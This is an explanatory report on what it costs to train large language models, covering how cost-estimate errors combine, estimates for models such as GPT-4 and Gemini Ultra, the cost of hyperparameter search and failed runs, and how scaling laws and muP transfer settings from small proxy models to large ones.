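On average, AI chips account for only 44% of the cost of a final training run, so multiplying the number of chips by their retail price leaves out about half of the hardware cost. If staff pay excludes company shares, hardware's share of development cost rises to 61–76% and energy's to 2–7%.

Gemini Ultra's 49% staff share is probably unusual. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, so its hardware is cheap. The Gemini paper also lists 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4 and 25 for GPT-3, which raises the staff estimate. The number of contributors rose elevenfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but the staff share hardly changed, because hardware spending over all of development rose even faster, from $4 million to $90 million.

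Google's chips are also the hardest to price, because Google had never sold them. Cottier and colleagues estimated what a TPU costs to manufacture and what a GPU of equal performance would sell for, then took the geometric mean. For the fourth-generation TPU, they estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and an equivalent GPU price of about $12,100, which gives a mean of about $5,200. The true cost to Google could be more than twice that or less than half.

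### How errors combine

Because the cost formula only multiplies and divides, an error of 20% in any input produces an error of about 20% in the cost, and errors in several inputs multiply. For GPT-3's operations on H100s, reasonable choices of utilisation and price give these costs, in thousands of dollars:

| Utilisation | $2.35 an hour | $2.74 | $3.53 | $5.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 691 | 805 | 1,038 | 1,755 |
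| 40% | 518 | 604 | 778 | 1,316 |
| 50% | 415 | 483 | 623 | 1,053 |

The highest figure is 4.2 times the lowest, even though all the figures use 2026 market prices and the same operation count.

The corners of such a table exaggerate the likely error, since all the inputs would have to be wrong in the same direction. If three independent inputs are each uncertain by a factor of two, the worst case is a factor of eight, but the 90% range is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. This is because the logarithms of such errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

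Epoch AI did this by simulation in the 2023 report. Cottier gave each input a 90% range:

- hardware price and operation count, each from half to twice the central estimate
- utilisation, from 10% to 60%
- time until the owner replaces the hardware, from one to four years

A program then drew a random value for every input, calculated the cost and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 90% of the results ran from 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate. Setting every input to its most expensive extreme would give a cost about 28 times the central estimate.

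The 2024 paper used the same method with more inputs, and found 90% ranges of 0.3 to 4 times the central figure for models trained on GPUs and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. That gives a range of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4, around a central figure of $40 million, and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra, around $30 million. These ranges overlap so much that Gemini Ultra could easily have cost more than GPT-4, although the paper names GPT-4 as the more expensive.

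A simulation also covers only the uncertainties that its author includes. Cottier's 90% range for the cost of training GPT-3 was $5 million to $33 million in 2022 and about $0.2 million to $5.5 million in 2023. The two ranges barely overlap because neither allowed for the choice between a renter's price and an owner's. An error range for a training cost is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which price it assumes.

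### Models of 2025 and 2026

For newer models, the operation count is often the least certain input. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, it had better evidence about the cluster's size and the run's length than about the number of operations. It therefore multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and a rental price, instead of calculating chip-hours from the operation count. It estimates that the final runs of all the models OpenAI released or announced in the year to March 2025 cost about half a billion dollars in total, so GPT-4.5 must have cost less.

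GPT-6 Astra is more expensive by any measure. Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10^26 operations would take 660 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $1.8 billion at $2.74 an hour. OpenAI's cost was probably lower. It probably used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which SemiAnalysis describes as much cheaper per unit of computing, and a company of its size doesn't pay the general market rate. If the rental cost is twice the amortised cost, as is usual, the amortised figure would be around $0.9 billion. A threefold error in the operation count alone could put the rental figure as low as $0.6 billion or as high as $5.4 billion.

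For most 2026 Claude models, Anthropic's limit of 10^26 operations implies a ceiling of about $190 million at the same price and utilisation. The actual cost could exceed this, because chips tend to run well below 40% utilisation while a model generates text for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also trains on Google and Amazon chips, for which an H100 rental price is only a stand-in.

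## How hyperparameter search and failed runs add to the bill

The costs in the previous section cover one run in which every setting is already right and nothing breaks. Finding those settings beforehand can add from a few per cent of the final run's cost to many times that cost, depending mainly on the number of trials and the size of the trial models.

### Why developers have to search

No formula gives the best settings, so developers find them by trial and error. *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012) describes the standard procedure, in which developers pick some candidate settings, train a model with each, measure its error on data held back from training, and keep the settings that gave the lowest error.

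A bad hyperparameter value can ruin a run. The loss (the model's prediction error, which training should reduce) may suddenly shoot up and never recover, which engineers call divergence. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) saw this happen in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which compared 11 optimisers, the algorithms that use the results of the backward pass to change the weights. They tuned the optimisers on runs of 128,000 steps (updates of the weights), then reused those settings for runs twice as long. One optimiser, Sophia, diverged shortly after step 130,000, too late for the shorter runs to reveal the problem.

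More often, a run with a bad hyperparameter value finishes but produces a worse model than the same money could have bought. This is harder to notice, because the developer doesn't know how good the model would have been with better settings.

Tuning is expensive partly because the best value for one setting can depend on the others. Semenov and colleagues note that the best learning rate can change with the batch size or the length of training, and Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, describe such interactions as poorly understood. If settings didn't interact, a developer with five settings and three candidate values for each could find the best combination in 11 runs, by starting from any combination and trying the two alternatives for each setting in turn. When settings do interact, a search that changes one at a time can get stuck at a combination that no single change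 improves, even though changing two together would.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) went through the settings repeatedly until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. In one of their examples, a longer warm-up (the opening phase, when the learning rate gradually rises) cut the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size then cut it to 3.263. They found this procedure too expensive for their larger models, so for those they searched only the settings whose best values had shifted with model size or the amount of data.

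### Grid search, random search and early stopping

Grid search deals with interactions between settings by trying every combination of values. Three values for each of five settings means 3^5 = 243 runs, and a sixth setting raises that to 729. At Lambda's price of $4.6 million a run, a 243-run search with full-size GPT-3 models would have cost $1.1 billion.

The developer would learn very little from most of those runs. Bergstra and Bengio found that for most of their data sets, only a few settings had much effect. If only the learning rate matters, a 243-run grid tests just three learning rates, 81 times each. Random search picks a new value for every setting in each trial, so 243 trials test 243 learning rates. With fewer trials, a grid gets very coarse. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials for six settings,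 which is enough for only about two values per setting in a grid.

The number of random trials a developer needs depends on how rare good combinations are. If a fraction p of all combinations is good enough, n trials all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit,

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p).

The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) applies this formula to a case in which only some settings matter, and good values fill half the range of each one that does. If two settings matter, p is 1/4 and 11 trials are enough, however many other settings the model has.

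Random search takes far fewer trials than a full grid when most settings hardly matter, but it can take more when they all do. Suppose the good values fill a third of each setting's range, so that a grid with three evenly spaced values per setting is sure to hit them. If two of the five settings matter, p is 1/9 and random search needs 26 trials, compared with 243 for the full grid. If all five matter, p is 1/243 and random search needs 727 trials, three times as many as the grid.

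In Bergstra and Bengio's tests on small image-recognition networks, random search usually found models as good as those from a grid, or better, in a small fraction of the computing time. They also tested a type of network with 32 settings, comparing random search with experts who had combined grid search with their own judgement. Random search matched the experts on four of seven data sets and beat them on one. The settings that mattered differed between data sets, so a developer with new data can't simply look up which ones to search.

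Another approach, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial. It can need fewer trials, but according to Li and colleagues, the standard versions do no better than random search when there are many settings to tune.

Developers can also save money by stopping weak trials early. In successive halving, all the candidates train for a short time, the worse half drop out, and the rest train for longer, until one remains. Many versions keep a third each time instead of half. With 81 candidates, the costs are:

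| Round | Candidates | Length of each trial, as a share of a full run | Cost of the round, in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1/81 | 1 |
| 2 | 27 | 1/27 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The search uses as much compute as five full runs, instead of 81. If the surviving candidates continue from where they stopped instead of restarting each round, it uses as much as 3.7 full runs.

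The compute for those five full runs could instead have trained five candidates to the end. The better choice depends on how early in training good settings can be recognized, which the developer rarely knows in advance. Hyperband, the method Li and colleagues propose, deals with this uncertainty by repeating the search with different numbers and lengths of initial trials. In this example it would run five searches, ranging from one that starts with 81 very short trials to one with five full-length trials, at a total cost of about 25 full runs. Li and colleagues report that Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods on various problems, though these tests predate large language models.

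For language models, early results can be a poor guide to which settings will finish best. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the rate falls. Some settings also reduce the loss quickly at first and then stall. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs, which rules out dropping a candidate after 1/81 of its training. A developer who follows this advice can still cut costs by testing settings on smaller models.

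### From trials to a multiplier

The costs of all these trials can be added up in a formula for the development multiplier:

K = 1 + (n₁ × c₁ + n₂ × c₂ + …) + w

The 1 represents the cost of the final run. Each n is the number of trials of one kind, and each c is the cost of one of those trials as a fraction of the final run's cost. Trials also include experiments on data and design, and tests of the finished model. The last term, w, is the cost of work lost to failures and restarts, also relative to the cost of the final run.

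If nothing fails, ten full-size trials before the final run give K = 1 + 10 × 1 = 11. If the developer releases the best of the ten instead of training again, K is 10. Such a search also takes a long time. Ten full-size GPT-3 trials, at 13 days each on 10,000 V100s, would have taken more than four months.

Small trials change the result completely. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so if the developer reduces the data in proportion to the model, a model one tenth the size needs one tenth of the tokens and costs one hundredth as much. A model one thirtieth the size costs 1/900. The table applies this to the searches described above, leaving out lost work:

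| Search | Cost of a full-length trial, in final runs | Cost of the search, in final runs | K | Added to GPT-3's $4.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trials at full size | 1 | 10 | 11 | $46 million |
| 243 trials at one tenth the size | 1/100 | 2.43 | 3.43 | $11.2 million |
| 243 trials at one thirtieth the size | 1/900 | 0.27 | 1.27 | $1.2 million |
| 26 random trials at one tenth the size | 1/100 | 0.26 | 1.26 | $1.2 million |
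| 81 candidates at one tenth the size, with early stopping | 1/100 | 0.05 | 1.05 | $0.2 million |

The size of the trial models affects the cost of a search more than the number of trials does. If the training data shrinks in proportion to the model, 243 trials at one thirtieth the size cost far less than a single full-size trial. But OpenAI trained the smaller versions of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens as the largest. A tenth-size model trained that way costs a tenth as much as the final run, so a 243-run search would add the cost of 24.3 final runs instead of 2.43. The calculation also assumes that settings which suit the small model suit the large one, or that the developer has a rule for converting them.

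The last term, w, depends on how often a run fails and how much time each failure wastes. Training software regularly saves a copy of the model, so a hardware fault wastes only the time since the last copy, plus the time to restart. Suppose a run needs 30 days of useful work, saves a copy every two hours and fails 60 times. Each failure wastes an hour of training on average. If restarting takes another hour, the total loss is 120 hours, and w = 120 / 720 ≈ 0.17.

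Divergence can cost more, because the engineers may have to go back several days and change the settings. A run abandoned halfway adds 0.5 to w. If the final run's cost is calculated from total chip-hours, it may already include this lost work, and the formula would then count it twice.

### Early estimates and the architecture-search error

Researchers began to publish figures for the cost of experiments in 2019. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, summarised the cost of a research result R as

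Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of examples in the training data and H is the number of hyperparameter experiments. They call this a simplification, since different settings can change the cost per example and the equation ignores repeated passes through the data. It also treats every experiment as the same size. In terms of the formula for K, every c is 1, so H experiments cost H times as much as one run.

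Schwartz and colleagues gave examples of how large H could get. Google researchers trained more than 12,800 networks in one automated search for better designs, and DeepMind researchers tried 1,500 combinations of settings for one kind of language model. Schwartz and colleagues added that papers often under-report the number of experiments, and proposed that researchers publish the total number of operations used to produce a result, including tuning.

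Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, had the logs of a complete project. They counted every job behind LISA, a program for analysing sentence structure that Strubell and others had published the year before:

| Work | Jobs | GPU-hours | Cloud cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model once | 1 | 120 | $52–$175 |
| Tuning it for a new data set (estimate) | 24 | 2,880 | $1,238–$4,205 |
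| The whole project | 4,789 | 239,942 | $103,000–$350,000 |

The project took 172 days and included 123 small grid searches. Some jobs crashed after three minutes, and others ran for nine days. Overall, the project used 2,000 times as much chip time as training the model once.

LISA's multiplier can't apply to a model like GPT-3. Multiplying $4.6 million by 2,000 gives $9.2 billion, nearly twice what Denain and Wu estimate OpenAI spent on research compute in all of 2024. LISA's developers could afford thousands of jobs because a full training run cost less than $200. As the final run gets more expensive, developers have to run fewer full-size trials.

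*The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020), by Sharir and colleagues at the company AI21 Labs, gives both kinds of multiplier. For versions of Google's BERT model, each price range runs from the cost of a single run to the cost with tuning:

| Parameters | One run | With tuning and repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

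Sharir and colleagues' upper figure is always 20 times their lower one because they assumed two sets of hyperparameters and ten runs of each. Repeating the runs averages out chance, since the same settings give a slightly different model each time.

Sharir and colleagues guessed that Google's much larger T5, with 11 billion parameters, might have cost $10 million for the whole project. They put a single run at well above $1.3 million at list prices and assumed two or three runs of the large model, plus hundreds of small ones. That makes K less than 8, not 20, with most of the extra money going to small models. These figures are educated guesses from outside Google, and the researchers warn of substantial error bars.

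Strubell and colleagues also produced the best-known estimate from this period, which turned out to be wrong. It was for the neural architecture search that produced the Evolved Transformer, a Google translation model. In this kind of search, a program tries thousands of network designs and keeps the best. They calculated that the search would take 274,120 hours on a machine with eight P100 GPUs, cost $0.9 million to $3.2 million and emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

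Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), who included the designers of the search, found in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that Strubell and colleagues' emissions estimate was 88 times too high. The search tested designs on a small stand-in task, using a smaller network that needed 2.3 times less computation per step and batches one eighth the size. Strubell and colleagues had assumed that it tested each design at full size, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of about five came from assuming ordinary GPUs in an average American data centre, when Google had used its own more efficient chips and data centres.

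Strubell and colleagues' famous figure was for running the search on GPUs, but they also estimated its cost on Google's chips, and that estimate was close to right. It was based on the smaller network and came to 32,623 chip-hours, or $44,000 to $147,000. Patterson and colleagues report that the search used 200 chips for 6.8 days, which is 32,640 chip-hours.

With early stopping, the search needed 979 million training steps instead of 3.6 billion, because it dropped more than 13,000 of its 15,000 designs at the first checkpoint.

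Some later papers then made a second mistake, according to *Good News About the Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training* (Patterson, 2022). They mistook the estimated cost of the whole search for the cost of training the one model it found, and reported that training the Evolved Transformer took two million GPU-hours and cost millions of dollars. Patterson says the training actually took 120 hours on Google's chips and cost $40.

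Even by the corrected estimate, the search used about 280 times the compute of training the medium-sized Evolved Transformer once, based on the operation counts that Patterson and colleagues give. Google reused the design, however, so attributing the whole search to that model would be misleading. Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the design for Meena, a chatbot, avoided about 15 times the emissions of the search. A developer that uses one search for many models can assign only a fraction of its cost to each.

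Patterson and colleagues expected much smaller multipliers for large language models, because a developer can't repeat a month-long run many times. They cite one automated search in which exploring the options cost about as much as the final training, which would make K about 2. They also point out that outsiders can't verify what a paper reports about its preliminary experiments.

### What poor tuning costs

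A developer can keep K low by doing little tuning, but the final run may then need more compute to reach the same quality. Wen and colleagues measured this on a model with 100 million parameters. They used the training recipe from the GPT-3 paper, which later researchers had often copied, and changed only the learning rate. With a better learning rate, the model reached the same loss on as little as half the text, so a developer who kept the original value could pay twice as much for the same result. This finding may not apply to the full-size GPT-3, which is 1,750 times larger and used a different learning rate.

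Poor tuning had also misled researchers about which optimisers were best. Many papers claimed that a new optimiser was twice as fast as AdamW, the standard one. When Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW as carefully as ten other optimisers, none was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast. For small models, correcting a single AdamW setting could speed up training more than switching to another optimiser.

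Good settings for one optimiser can be bad for another. Weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for another optimiser, Lion. Doubling the learning rate from its best value was enough to reduce one optimiser's advantage over another. A developer who changes the optimiser therefore has to pay to redo some of the tuning.

Even very thorough searches can rank optimisers differently. Semenov and colleagues considered a full grid too costly but still trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours. They ranked AdEMAMix and MARS above Muon, while Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above MARS. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the difference to batch size, and some of it to how each team tuned the learning rate.

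Some training methods also need more tuning than others. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, gave AdamW and Muon the same budget of 23 candidate settings. With the full budget, Muon reached a lower loss from the same data in every comparison. With fewer candidates, Muon's expected result fell further short of its best than AdamW's did. The language models in this test had at most 34 million parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports on AlgoPerf, a benchmark that encourages methods that need little tuning. In one track, a method must handle nine different tasks with a single fixed set of hyperparameters.

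If tuning makes the final run s times as efficient, that run costs 1/s as much as an untuned one, and the total including trials is K/s times the untuned cost. Tuning therefore saves money when s is greater than K, if K includes no overhead other than tuning. With a twofold speed-up, the 243 trials at one thirtieth the size give a K of 1.27 and cut the total bill by 37%. At one tenth the size, K is 3.43, and the same search costs more than it saves.

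## Tuning small models to set up a large one

Developers of the largest models can usually train each one only once, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out. They therefore run their searches on much smaller models and use the results to choose the final model's size and hyperparameters and to predict its loss. The savings depend on how small the trial models can be while their results still apply to the large one.

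### Predicting loss from a ladder of small models

To fit a scaling law, a developer trains a series of models, each several times larger than the last, and fits a curve to their final losses. Extending the curve gives the expected loss at full size. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the first widely used scaling laws for language models in 2020. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which surveys such results, reports that loss in their fit is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%.

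Their results also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this put too much of the compute into model size. They estimated that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate, and that the best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that following the newer law instead of the older one cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and by a factor of four for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

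Hoffmann and colleagues attributed part of the error to Kaplan's team using the same learning-rate schedule for every training length, which made the shorter runs perform worse than they could have. A mistake like this in small experiments can waste far more money on the large run than the experiments cost.

OpenAI used this kind of forecast for GPT-4 because extensively tuning a model that large isn't feasible, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It trained smaller models with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute and fitted the curve L = aC^b + c to their results, where L is loss, C is compute, and c is the loss that more compute can't remove. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on a body of its own code, and the prediction was highly accurate. If the final run cost $40 million, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, the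 largest of the smaller models would have cost at most about $4,000.

Forecasts can also guide the choice of training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, from a university institute in Abu Dhabi. The developers compared mixtures of text using the benchmark scores they predicted for each at full scale, rather than the small models' scores. This led them to use more web text.

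A loss forecast assumes that every model on the ladder and the final large model train with hyperparameters about equally good for their sizes, but it doesn't provide them.

### Why the best learning rate moves with width

Copying the small model's settings usually fails because the best learning rate depends on width, the number of units in each layer. Each unit sums contributions from every unit in the layer below. Before training, the weights are random and the contributions largely cancel, so their sum grows only as √n, where n is the width. Developers offset this growth by making the initial weights smaller in wider networks.

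Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the effects of the changes add up instead of cancelling, and the total grows with the layer's width, n. Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW derives, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the measured error. At the same learning rate, widening a layer from 256 to 4,096 units therefore makes each step change its output about 16 times as much, so a rate that suited the small model can make the large one diverge.

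Dividing the learning rate by 16 throughout the network solves this problem but makes the embedding layer learn 16 times too slowly. That layer turns each token into a list of numbers by looking them up, without summing over the width, so a given learning rate changes its output by the same amount per step at any width.

The maximal update parametrisation, or muP, gives each kind of layer its own rule. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out the rules for Adam. When width grows 16-fold, they work like this:

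| Layer | Initial weights, standard practice | Initial weights, muP | Learning rate, muP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | same | same | same |
| Hidden layers | ÷ 4 | ÷ 4 | ÷ 16 |
| Output layer | ÷ 4 | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 |

The figures for initial weights are their typical sizes. muP also changes attention, dividing the scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors instead of its square root.

When the researchers widened a small image-recognition network from 256 to 8,192 units under standard practice, the best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten. Under muP, the best learning rate at a width of 128 units was also the best at 8,192.

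The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Write the large model's training code with the muP rules, measured from a base width such as 256.
2. Check the code by training models of several widths for a few steps. If the numbers inside some layer change more, or less, as width grows, the code has a mistake.
3. Shrink the model to the base width and run a random search on this small proxy, using less text than the final run will.
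4. Copy the best settings to the large model, let the rules rescale them, and train it once.

The proxy can't be arbitrarily small. In the experiments, settings generally carried over from proxies that were at least 256 units wide and four layers deep and had trained for at least 5,000 steps. Dropout, weight decay and other settings that mainly prevent overfitting carried over badly, because their best values depend on how much data there is.

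### What the first transfers cost

*Tensor Programs V* compares searching on a small proxy with searching on the full-size model, using equal compute. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, that compute allowed five trials at full size or 64 on a proxy with 4 million. The researchers repeated each search 25 times. The median results on a standard translation score were close, at 35.00 for the full-size search and 35.33 for the proxy, but the proxy search was much less likely to give a poor result. A quarter of the full-size searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for the proxy searches. Copying settings from the proxy without muP made the large model diverge.

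To tune two versions of BERT, the researchers ran 256 trials on a proxy with 13 million parameters, with each trial a tenth as long as a full run. The search used about as much compute as one training run of BERT-large, the bigger version, which has 350 million parameters. BERT-large reached a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an existing well-tuned version. If the whole search is counted toward BERT-large, K is about 2, far below the 20 that Sharir and colleagues had assumed for models of this kind.

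The largest test used the GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its proxy had 40 million, and the search took 467 runs, of which 350 processed 4 billion tokens each and 117 processed 16 billion. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the cost relative to the final run was

0.04 × (350 × 4 + 117 × 16) / (6.7 × 300) = 0.065,

with parameters and tokens in billions. The paper rounds this to 7%. About a fifth of the runs diverged, and the formula charges them at full length, so the real share may be slightly lower.

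The model tuned this way reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. On most tests it did about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from tuning, because the comparison run used an older form of attention by mistake. The tuned model also kept diverging with 16-bit numbers, so the researchers trained it with 32-bit ones. On the V100s they used, 32-bit arithmetic has at most half the peak speed of 16-bit, but the 7% figure is based on the number of operations and doesn't include this slowdown. The switch could easily have used more chip time than all 467 trials.

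The cost of such a search depends on the proxy model and doesn't grow with the size of the target model. The same 467 runs would have used 0.25% as many operations as the final training run of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That would be about $12,000 at Lambda's price, though the actual cost would probably be higher because small models tend to use chips less efficiently.

Later work suggests that most of muP's benefit comes from not lowering the embedding layer's learning rate as width grows. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, tested all 16 combinations of the four changes that separate muP from a standard set-up in which every layer's learning rate falls with width. Exempting only the embedding layer made hyperparameters transfer about as well in the standard set-up as in muP. They add that muP's theory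 relies on assumptions that don't hold in real training, such as the number of steps being small compared with the width, so its success is partly unexplained.

### Formulas fitted to thousands of runs

A developer can also skip the theory, train models of many sizes with many settings, and fit a formula to the best ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, did this on the largest scale so far published at the time. They trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Their "Step Law" is

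learning rate = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embedding layer, and D the number of training tokens.

They tested the law on a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, a combination they had kept out of the fit. To find the true optimum, they trained 120 models of that size with different settings. The law's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best, while those from earlier OpenAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek formulas gave losses more than 0.9% above it. On Kaplan's curve, making up a 0.9% gap in loss takes about 20% more compute, and making up a 0.09% gap takes about 2% more.

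Li and colleagues put the cost of the study at over $1 million. A million H800 hours is about 4.5 times the chip time that GPT-3's final run would need on H100s. The work was supported by a Chinese national science programme and the Chinese company StepFun, where most of the team worked. The team promised to release all its loss measurements and trained models. Anyone can use the formulas for free, and developers who do so have a lower K because someone else has already paid for the experiments. K2-Horizon's developers also benefited from other companies' work, taking the dimensions of three of their models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and starting from the batch size that DeepSeek had published for its V3 model.

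A published formula may be unreliable for a model unlike those it was fitted to. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the Step Law gives a learning rate of 0.000058, close to the 0.00006 that OpenAI used. For the smallest GPT-3 model, it gives about 0.01, 17 times OpenAI's value, so the match for the largest model is probably a coincidence. Both models lie outside the range of the fit, which stopped at a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. OpenAI's value for the small model may also have been poor, since Wen and colleagues found that the GPT-3 recipe's learning rate was far from the best for a model of similar size.

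Fitted formulas differ even in whether they raise or lower the learning rate as the amount of training text grows. When the text doubles, the Step Law raises the learning rate by 24%, while the formula in Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, lowers it by 22%. One reason is that the Step Law also increases the batch size, which allows a higher learning rate, while Zhou and colleagues kept the batch size fixed. By the usual square-root rule for batch size, this accounts for less than half of the gap. The two teams also lowered the learning rate differently during training. Such a formula is reliable only with the training setup it was fitted on.

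Zhou and colleagues compared their formula with muP transfer on two mixture-of-experts models, with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula did better on both. After a final phase of training on higher-quality text, the smaller model scored 43.5% with the formula and 42.2% with muP on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They found that a newer component, which keeps attention scores from growing too large, had already removed much of the instability that muP was meant to prevent. Tuning separate learning rates for four parts of the network brought almost no improvement.

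Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, reached the opposite conclusion about separate settings. Their team at Apple tuned the learning rate and several other optimiser settings separately for each of 13 types of component. They searched on a model with 50 million parameters and transferred the results to a run with about 600 times the compute. That run reached the same loss 1.32 times as fast as a run with one well-tuned setting for the whole network. This saves 24% of the final run's compute, as much as about 145 of the small trials use. But the speedup was 2.3-fold on the small model and shrank slowly as models grew, so it may be much smaller for a leading model.

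### Depth, batch size and longer training

The original muP theory covers only width. A final run is usually also deeper and longer than the trials and uses a larger batch size, and each of these differences needs its own correction.

In a deep network, every layer adds its output to a running total, so more layers mean a larger change at each training step. *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026) shows that the best learning rate changes with depth in small image networks, but stays the same when each layer's contribution is scaled down in proportion to the number of layers. With this scaling and the optimisers Muon and MOGA, the same range of learning rates worked well for language models with 2 to 128 layers.

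Mlodozeniec and colleagues scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large gets twice the rate. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports an independent experiment that fits this rule well. Cutting the batch from 64 to 8 lowered the best rate from about 1.5 to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rule predicts 0.53. The shift was the same at both model widths tested, so a developer can redo this part of the tuning on a small model.

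Choosing the batch size itself is harder. A scaling law in N and D counts only total tokens, so it doesn't show how to divide them between more steps and larger batches. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a law with separate terms for the two. K2-Horizon's developers instead scaled their planned batch down for three small models and compared it with half that size, trying nine learning rates for each. The smaller batch lowered the training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%. On text held back from training, the loss fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% for two of the models and rose slightly for the third. The developers halved the batch for the 375-billion-parameter model based on this rather thin evidence.

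Differences in training length cause the most trouble when settings are transferred from a small model to a large one. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls them a major challenge. *Tensor Programs V* had reported that settings carry over to longer training, based partly on GPT-3 trials in which similar settings worked best at 4 billion and 16 billion tokens. But the learning rates in those trials were drawn at random from a range spanning a factor of 1,000, so the trials could easily have missed a twofold shift in the best learning rate.

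Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that with a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls with the square root of the number of steps, so they would predict a twofold shift for training four times as long. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* finds that it falls with the cube root in its own set-up. If the final run is 100 times as long as the trials, the first rule divides the learning rate by 10 and the second by 4.6. The cube-root rule comes from runs of 5,000 to 20,000 steps, while K2-Horizon's largest model trained for 450,000.

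Simple rules like these may also become less accurate as training gets longer. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. The best learning rate at the largest scales was higher than a straight-line extrapolation on logarithmic axes predicted. For the largest model, they estimated the best rate for 100 billion tokens from sweeps on 5 billion and 8 billion. Training at that rate would have needed 17% more compute to make up for the error. Extrapolating how much the direction of the weights changes at each step, instead of the learning rate, reduced the extra compute to 1.2%.

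### New designs, instability and reinforcement learning

When developers change the architecture or optimiser, they may need new transfer rules. *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (August 2025) still described extending muP to mixture-of-experts models as an open challenge. Several papers have since proposed rules, including *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026). K2-Horizon's developers found that the number of experts hardly affected the best learning rate. In small models with 4 to 128 experts, it varied between about 0.003 and 0.01 with no clear trend, and it was 0.0075 for both the sparsest model and one without experts. They call these results noisy, and batch size and training length varied between the runs.

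Most transfer rules were worked out for Adam and a few other common optimisers, according to *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), which studies newer optimisers related to Muon. A developer who adopts a new optimiser early may have to derive and test its transfer rules as well as tune its settings.

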